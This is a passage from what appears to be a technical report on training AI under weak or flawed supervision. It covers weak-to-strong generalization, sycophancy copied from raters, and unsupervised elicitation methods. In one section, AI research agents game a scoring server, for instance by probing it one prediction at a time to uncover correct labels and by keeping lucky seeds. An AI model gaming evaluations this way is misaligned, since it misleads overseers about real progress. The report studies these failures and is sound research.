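| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because training rewarded them only for matching the supervisors' labels. But no remedy worked on every task. Taking small steps, with each model labeling data for a slightly larger one, helped little on the text questions and not at all on the ChatGPT comparisons.

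The poor result on the ChatGPT comparisons is the most relevant to human feedback, but the "clean" labels for that task were human choices between answers. A model with a PGR of 1 would therefore have learned the raters' preferences, including any preference for flattery.

### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss adds the student's own opinion to the label it trains on:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

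The supervisor's label is a probability, and the student's answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as 1, which relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common.

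Suppose the supervisor's labels on the false-belief prompts give the truthful answer a probability of 0.34, and α is 0.75. If the student favours the truthful answer, the loss trains it to give that answer a probability of 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 = 0.835. If it favours the flattering answer, the target for the truthful answer is 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.085. The loss strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, so it can help only if the student still favours the truthful one after the early part of training, when the supervisor's labels have most of the weight.

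### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With ordinary fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the text questions and 0.05 on the ChatGPT comparisons, but finding that peak requires clean labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical bounds that point to the same problem, with the student's results limited by the supervisor's quality and by training too long on its labels.

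Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suspected that large models have difficulty reproducing a small model's mistakes, and they tested this by controlling how predictable the mistakes were. They trained linear classifiers on one model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the activations and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random, with the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a reproducible supervisor. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

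Another experiment tested a behavior close to sycophancy. The researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's verdict as an opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The label always matched that opinion, so a student could fit the training data perfectly by agreeing with it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still gave real gains on several tasks.

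This suggests the main results may overstate how well a student would do with human feedback. Language models learn from human writing and may predict human judgments, including mistakes, far better than a GPT-4 model predicts the mistakes of a tiny relative. (This is the problem of the human-simulating reporter in the diamond example.) The students may also have seen many of the tasks during pretraining, in text written by people who knew the answers. Burns and colleagues checked this second concern with image models that had never trained on labels of any kind. A supervisor with 56.6% accuracy still produced a student with 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of about 0.42), so a student can outperform its supervisor without prior exposure to the answers.

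### Why a student can beat its supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) identifies two effects, correction and spread. If a supervisor mislabels one in five of a group of very similar programs, a student that treats similar programs alike can't fit both the correct and incorrect labels, so its best fit gives the whole group the majority label. Spread occurs when the student treats cases the supervisor left unlabelled like the labelled cases they resemble. Both effects help only when most labels among similar examples are right. On the false-belief prompts, most labels favour the flattering answer, so correction would turn a 66% preference for flattery into a unanimous one, and spread would extend it to new prompts.

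Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the gain. They measure errors as average squared differences, and they call the difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels the misfit. Their theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the student differs from the supervisor's labels by 4, both measured as squared distances, the student's error is at most 6. The proof treats every possible way of answering as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, and the reachable points form a convex set (one with no dents or holes), then the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at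 the student. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

The convexity condition holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. If the student can only approximate the truth, or is trained on a limited number of labels, the result still holds with some added error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, using a Kullback-Leibler divergence as the misfit.

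The theorem guarantees improvement only from the supervisor's errors that the student fails to learn. Large language models can easily represent whether an answer agrees with the user, so a supervisor's habit of scoring flattery higher may add nothing to the misfit, and the student can copy it in full.

A student can have a good PGR and still flatter more than its supervisor. Suppose false-belief prompts make up a tenth of a test. The supervisor is right on 30% of them and on 70% of the other prompts, or 66% overall. The ceiling model is right on 90% of both kinds. A student trained on the supervisor's labels reaches 90% on the ordinary prompts but learns to flatter on the false-belief ones, where it is right only 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 82%, so it recovers 16 of the 24 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, a PGR of 0.67.

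### When the errors are systematic

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) splits a supervisor's error into the part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and the part that it can't, which it filters out. A supervisor's accuracy depends on the sum of the two parts, so it poorly predicts what the student will learn. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the larger part of the error. A rater who makes many haphazard mistakes could therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate rater with a slight, consistent bias toward flattery.

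A developer can't tell from unlabelled data which kind of supervisor they have. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different true answers. Training on a particular supervisor's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first world but lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second. Without clean labels, any method for deciding whether to train on those labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

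To choose how much to trust each of *k* supervisors, however, a developer needs only enough clean labels to estimate at most *k* − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. The proofs cover linear learners with squared errors. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model isn't linear, so the exact number of labels needed may not carry over. In related work on language models, Burns and colleagues used clean labels to train linear classifiers on a student's internal activations. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels, while fine-tuning on clean labels gave 82%. So weak labels can make the right answers easier to extract from a model's activations, even when its own answers still contain the supervisor's mistakes.

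*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a supervisor whose errors come from an unbalanced set of training examples rather than from biased feedback. For example, most photos of cows might show pasture and most photos of camels desert, with a minority that break the pattern. If the minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's training photos as of the photos it labels for the student, the student always outperforms the supervisor given enough photos. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows, and it can vanish even with unlimited photos.

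In that theory, the supervisor's training labels are right on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover raters who reward flattery. The theory does describe a small reward model that learned from users who were mostly right and then has to label conversations with users who are mostly wrong. Liu, Dong and Lei propose a second round of training on the examples where the student is most confident, with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. They report consistent improvements for ten pairs of models on image benchmarks, without labels for which examples belong to the minority. A student that had become confidently sycophantic would presumably keep the wrong examples.

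Unfamiliar material can do more harm than a shift in proportions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) took a supervisor trained on ordinary photos and had it label photos with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of these, the student ended up worse than the supervisor. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, and then training adjusts both the student and the weight given to each supervisor. In one test, supervisors trained on comparisons about helpfulness had to label comparisons about harmlessness. On preference tasks like this one, RAVEN did 33% better than the best alternative. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any information about which one that was. But if all the supervisors favor flattery, the examples they agree on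 will train the student to flatter from the start.

Another approach, label refinement, tries to improve the labels before training on them. A developer shows the strong model some of the supervisor's examples and asks it to write new answers, hoping it will recognize the intended task and do it properly. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* by treating a language model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of responding. In their account, alignment changes how often the model uses each concept, and a weak supervisor uses roughly the right concepts but carries them out with some bias.

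Training directly on the weak labels teaches the bias along with the concept. Refinement avoids copying the weak answers, but the model still has to infer the concept from biased examples. If it assigns 90% probability to the right concept and 10% to another, a tenth of its new answers will come from the wrong one. More prompts produce more refined labels with the same mixture of concepts, so neither method reaches the intended behaviour even with unlimited data. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third procedure would reach it by working backwards from the distorted labels to the true mixture, but they call the procedure idealized and say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematics. In their test on grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on good solutions.

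### Choosing which labels to trust

The student doesn't need the supervisor's label for a question it can already answer correctly. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use clean labels from a different dataset, such as one of school science questions, to train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the probability is above 0.8, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

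They tested this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The table shows accuracy on three of the task types Burns and colleagues used.

| Training | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, all weak labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
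| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selected labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selection produced the best student every time, but its PGR ranged from 0.15 on BoolQ to 0.65 on the science questions. The confidence loss left the BoolQ student less accurate than its supervisor, which can happen when training reinforces a student's wrong predictions.

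In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead select which of the supervisor's labels to trust. A trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal numbers at the end of an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The researchers trained one on MMLU, which has clean labels, then used it on other multiple-choice tests. The supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged about 53% accuracy on those tests, but 98% of the labels the trust function selected were correct.

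They measured improvement from the untrained student's accuracy, which is stricter than PGR's method of measuring from the supervisor's. The largest student scored 79.4% before any training, compared with 52.6% for the supervisor and 87.0% after training on clean labels, so the untrained student would already have had a PGR of 0.78. Trust functions did well even on the stricter measure. With OLMo2-13B as the student, randomly chosen weak labels produced 12% of the improvement that clean labels did, and trusted labels produced 96%. Across eight students, training on trusted labels was significantly better than training on clean labels for one, significantly worse for two, and not significantly different for the other five.

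The advantage was smaller in mathematics. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 18.9% before training, 26.0% after training on a random selection of a weak model's labels, 26.6% with trusted labels and 27.4% with clean ones. Randomly selected labels were enough for most of the improvement. Trust functions also became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

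Both selection methods get their extra information from clean labels on related tasks, so they rely on a model's knowledge, or its mistakes, looking similar on the new task. Trust functions also require reading the supervisor's internal numbers, which is impossible when the supervisor is a human rater. Lang, Huang and Li's method examines the student instead, so it could also work with human raters. But practising on science questions teaches the student to recognize when it knows a fact, and no one has tested whether that would also help it recognize when raters have chosen a flattering answer over good advice.

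### From easy tasks to hard ones

A developer could also ignore the unreliable labels. Raters often judge easy tasks well, so in easy-to-hard generalization the developer trains a model only on those tasks and hopes that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Burns and colleagues ran some early experiments on this, using only clean labels.

The researchers started with chess because puzzles on the Lichess website have difficulty ratings, based on how often people of different strengths solve them. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, then tested them on the full range. The fine-tuned models generally did well on average and beat the same models without fine-tuning. They improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did about the same as the models without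 fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect guide because they measure how hard a whole puzzle is for people, and the models only had to find the first move.

For the text questions, the researchers rated difficulty by the size of the smallest model that could reliably answer. They kept the number of training examples fixed, so only the difficulty changed. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training set, though large models often did well after training on easy ones. In a third experiment, GPT-4 judged which question in each pair was easier, and students then trained on the easiest 30% or 50%. The preliminary results were good, and using a larger student helped more than in the main experiments. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, and some of the "easy" questions may have been hard, which would inflate the results.

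These experiments show that correct labels on easy tasks don't guarantee good results on the hardest ones. If the feedback has a shared bias, the easy tasks must also be free of that bias. A rater can easily tell whether a short program runs, but may still favor a flattering reply to a simple personal question. Even perfect labels on easy tasks can't rule out a human simulator like the one in the diamond example.

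### Automated researchers

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers was better. First, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

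Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the data or using interpretability tools. The agents came up with ideas, trained models, shared their findings on a forum, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without different starting points soon converged on similar ideas but still achieved almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

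One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines several of the ideas in this report:

1. Ask the strong model which answer is better, using different wordings and both orders, and record how strongly and how consistently it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example, from signs such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it.
3. Combine the strong model's opinion and the supervisor's label, according to how reliable each one seems.
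4. Train the student on the combined labels, replace the strong model's original opinion with the student's, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better. The supervisor prefers B, but is wrong 40% of the time on such examples. The combined probability for A is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the strong model still trains towards A. This is close to the procedure that Dawid and Skene applied to anaesthetists' ratings, with the strong model as an extra rater whose mistakes may differ from the supervisor's. Another method used the strong model's internal consistency to decide which labels to trust, and achieved a PGR of 0.93.

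The researchers then tested two of the best methods on new tasks, retuning only their settings. The better one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the best human-tuned method achieved about half that. The other achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate there.

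A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method tested the agents' most effective one, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the 0.78 method described above, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They think the tested method failed because the model's stated preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of asking for them might have helped.

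The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to get the correct labels. They also worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually right.
- Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept whichever run happened to score best.
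- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label for that example.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries. The chat task was the main test partly because it was harder to game. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much unless the limit was extremely strict, because the agents used their submissions more carefully.

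Even the legitimate results depended on clean feedback. The agents never saw the correct labels, but the server used those labels to score every idea. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. The score of 0.97 belongs to the best of many ideas, and a developer without clean labels could not have told that idea from one that scored 0.62. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times, though they kept their largest model and about half of the text tasks out of that process.

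The transfer tests are therefore the better guide to what such a developer could expect. They could let agents search for a method on a task with clean labels, then use it on a task without them. In the tests, this recovered nearly all of the gap on mathematics, either recovered half of it or made performance worse on code, and made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Retuning the settings for each new task may also have used clean labels. The supervisor in these experiments was a small model that often didn't know the answer, which is a different problem from a rater who knows the answer but prefers to be flattered.

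## Using the model's own consistency instead of labels

If flawed labels mainly show a capable model which task to do, a developer could discard them and look for the right answers in the model itself. Asking the model directly may not work, because a model that learned to imitate people or please raters can repeat their mistakes even when it has learned the right answers. Researchers have therefore looked for sets of answers that are consistent with each other, since true statements can't contradict each other. They call this unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to output what it has learned without external labels.

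### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for knowledge in a model's internal numbers. (Collin Burns later led the weak-to-strong experiments as well.) The method has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
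2. Run the model on both statements and record its internal numbers at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average over all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe, a simple classifier, to turn each set of numbers into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe never sees a correct answer. Training instead minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

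loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
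| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a probe that labels "cats are mammals" true and one that labels it false both get a perfect score. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, though they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle. Estimates of raters' error rates have the same ambiguity.

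CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so it apparently detected something more general than whether a review is positive.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real question. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have encoded correct answers that it didn't give, but correctly answered questions affected it in much the same way, so the drop may have come simply from the unfamiliar extra text.

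### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana". Such a probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Every question then falls into one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss is zero.

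The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can take a simple form. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They compared CCS with two standard ways of finding the main pattern in data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering.

In the first experiment, the methods classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes had sorted the prompts by their last word.

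The second experiment is closer to sycophancy. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, earlier examples showed Alice deliberately misclassifying companies because she dislikes capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors about companies while getting other topics right. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly avoided this mistake.

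The first two experiments make the distraction unusually obvious. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions needed several emphatic repetitions of the opinion before the result was as clear. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer, without representing her beliefs.

Still, PCA gives answers similar to CCS's without using consistency. In Burns and colleagues' tests, it averaged 70.1% accuracy. So the consistency requirement seems to contribute little, and both methods seem to find whatever stands out most in the model's internal numbers. Truth often stands out on standard benchmarks, which would explain the good results there.

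More elaborate consistency rules may not solve the problem. A language model needs to predict what different people will write, so it benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous individuals, which are mostly consistent too. A method that searches for a coherent set of answers could find what the user believes, or what raters would like to hear, as the human simulator in the diamond example would.

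### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels that the model finds coherent. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each set a score:

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples)) − contradictions

To get each probability, the researchers prompt the pretrained model with all the other labelled examples and measure how likely it rates the remaining label. They call this mutual predictability. For example, one claim might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. If the prompt labels the first claim "True", the model should rate "True" as more likely for the second, because one idea of harmlessness explains both labels. The model has also learned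 what "True" means, so ICM, unlike CCS, has a way to tell which group of claims is true.

Mutual predictability alone can favour giving every example the same label. The second part of the score prevents this by penalising contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this penalty, comparisons between answers nearly always all ended up with the same label.

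Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the existing ones. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
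4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on and makes the search stricter later. The third step matters because the penalty for a contradiction is small. With α at its usual starting value of 50, a drop in a single label's probability from 90% to 86% carries a larger penalty than a contradiction does.

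The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem is correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and in Alpaca the model judges which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. The figures for the untrained models are approximate, and the CCS column shows the best result over all layers and both directions.

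| Task | Untrained model | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choices) |

ICM performed nearly as well as correct labels and better than ordinary human labels. It also guessed whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post with 79.7% accuracy. People are bad at this task and were right about 60% of the time.

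Wen and colleagues checked whether the models simply tolerated wrong labels. They flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models did worse with these labels than with ICM's, presumably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task.

The Alpaca result says little about biases that people share, because the "correct" test answers there were majority votes of four human raters.

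### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. They started with nearly 400,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ignored the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained a reward model on those, and used that model to label the rest. They then trained a final reward model on the resulting labels. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

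The researchers then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the one trained with them. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% against the assistant trained with human labels, so both experimental assistants were well short of a finished product. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, and it may have biases.

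When a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, was trained on 5,000 comparisons, human labels produced a better reward model on average than ICM did, especially on difficult chat and maths questions. ICM can only draw out what a model already knows, while good labels can also teach it something new.

Wen and colleagues built another task to show this limit. They supposed that a developer likes poems about the sun, and made pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. Given only the question of which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. Many decisions about an assistant's behaviour are similarly specific to the company that makes it. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, says that people still need to supply a task description or a set of principles, because ICM gives them limited control over the model's behaviour.

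### A cheaper rival

ICM is slow because checking each new label means predicting all the existing ones again. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of ICM's success simpler methods can reproduce.

In the first test, showing the model two examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Even when the labels are meaningless, the model can learn from the examples what kind of question to expect and how to answer it.

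In the next method, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats. Bootstrapping closed 83 to 100% of the gap when the researchers also removed contradictions after each round. Fine-tuning on labels made this way closed 91 to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples on a task where ICM took hours to label 256.

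These results make it doubtful that ICM's search for mutual predictability is essential, although bootstrapping may increase predictability indirectly. They also suggest that the benchmarks are easy. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55%. (The researchers didn't test ICM at this size.)

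They also found that on TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which responses to a question had to share a label. For example, if four responses each name a different city as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital, and all four are marked false, the rule requires the model to label them all true or all false. If the model recognizes that one city is obviously wrong, it can then label the other three false as well. Part of ICM's 90.9% may therefore come from leaked answers.

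The results were also hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were right. Without correct answers to check against, a developer could not have known when to stop the search.

### Three harder tests

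These benchmarks had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, no feature that stood out more than truth, and a definite answer to every question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn. They tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and probes such as CCS and PCA. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, using a probe trained on correct labels for simple claims about which of two numbers is larger. They did not test ICM.

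**Features that stand out more than truth.** The first task was to pick the correct one of two maths solutions. The researchers added a sentence in which the user reports a professor's answer, chosen at random to match one of the solutions. This feature, which resembles sycophancy, did the most harm of the three tested, lowering accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly moved accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

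The other datasets contained a natural distraction. In LIAR, a collection of political statements that fact-checkers have rated, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its explicitness. The methods did fine when the prompt asked about political leaning or toxicity, so the prompt had little influence on what they found.

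Cluster-Norm, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is meant to remove such distractions. It groups similar pairs of statements and applies the third step of CCS to each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor's answers and found no appreciable improvement.

**Unbalanced training data.** A developer who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have almost no examples of it and won't know how many. CCS should have trouble with such unbalanced data. If every solution in the training data is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so subtracting each group's average also removes the difference between true and false. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, which should cause the same problem, both methods did at least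 as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues were surprised by this and don't explain it.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models, because it never used the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Many methods had already done poorly with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, attributes this partly to distracting features such as answer length.

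The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should score the maths solutions confidently and give the opinions middling scores. To measure this, the researchers pooled the two sets of scores in equal proportions and calculated how much of the total variance came from differences among the maths scores. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it gives all the opinions the same middling score.

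Every method scored below 60%, including some that did well on the maths. Some probes had only learned to distinguish maths from politics. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A developer looking at the scores would have seen confident judgments on questions that have no correct answer.

### Ensembles and easy labelled examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two additions. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, since one of them might track truth even if the most prominent pattern didn't. They reversed a probe's vote if it disagreed with the group on most examples. In another version, they weighted each probe by how well it did on the easy number comparisons. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't avoid the distraction in Civil Comments.

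The second addition was to train a single probe on two losses, the CCS loss on the unlabelled examples and an ordinary loss on the easy labelled ones. The easy examples were meant to rule out irrelevant patterns, while the unlabelled ones were meant to keep the probe suited to the real task. This sometimes helped, but the combined probe still tracked politics on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. On the computer commands, the larger model did better with the easy examples alone, because adding the unbalanced data brought back the problems that data had caused.

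The study used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. It didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Stronger models or other methods might do better. But the researchers used correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have, to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" and which layer of the model to read.

### Failures that nobody would notice

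Developers want to use these methods on tasks for which they have no correct answers, so they can't measure accuracy on those tasks. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would miss. A method could do well on GSM8K, then sort this system's actions by how polite its explanations are instead of by whether they break the law. The method's own measures wouldn't reveal the error, because a probe that tracks politeness perfectly has a CCS loss of zero.

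Some checks don't require knowing the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend testing a method on modified prompts, as they did with Alice. A developer can add a random opinion to each question and see whether the method's verdicts depend on it. Like the searches for bias described earlier, this check catches only the distractions that someone has thought to test. It also misses beliefs that the model absorbed from most of its training text, since those would be present with or without the added opinion. The next section covers a different use of consistency, which is training a model to give the same answer with and without such an opinion.

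### Peer prediction

The methods so far look for consistency within one model. Peer prediction compares answers from several models and rewards an answer for helping to predict the others. Economists developed it to pay people for honest reports when nobody can check them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original mechanism in 2005. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how it uses one person's report to estimate the probability of a second person's report, then rewards the first person with the logarithm of that probability.

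Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a later version to language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's:

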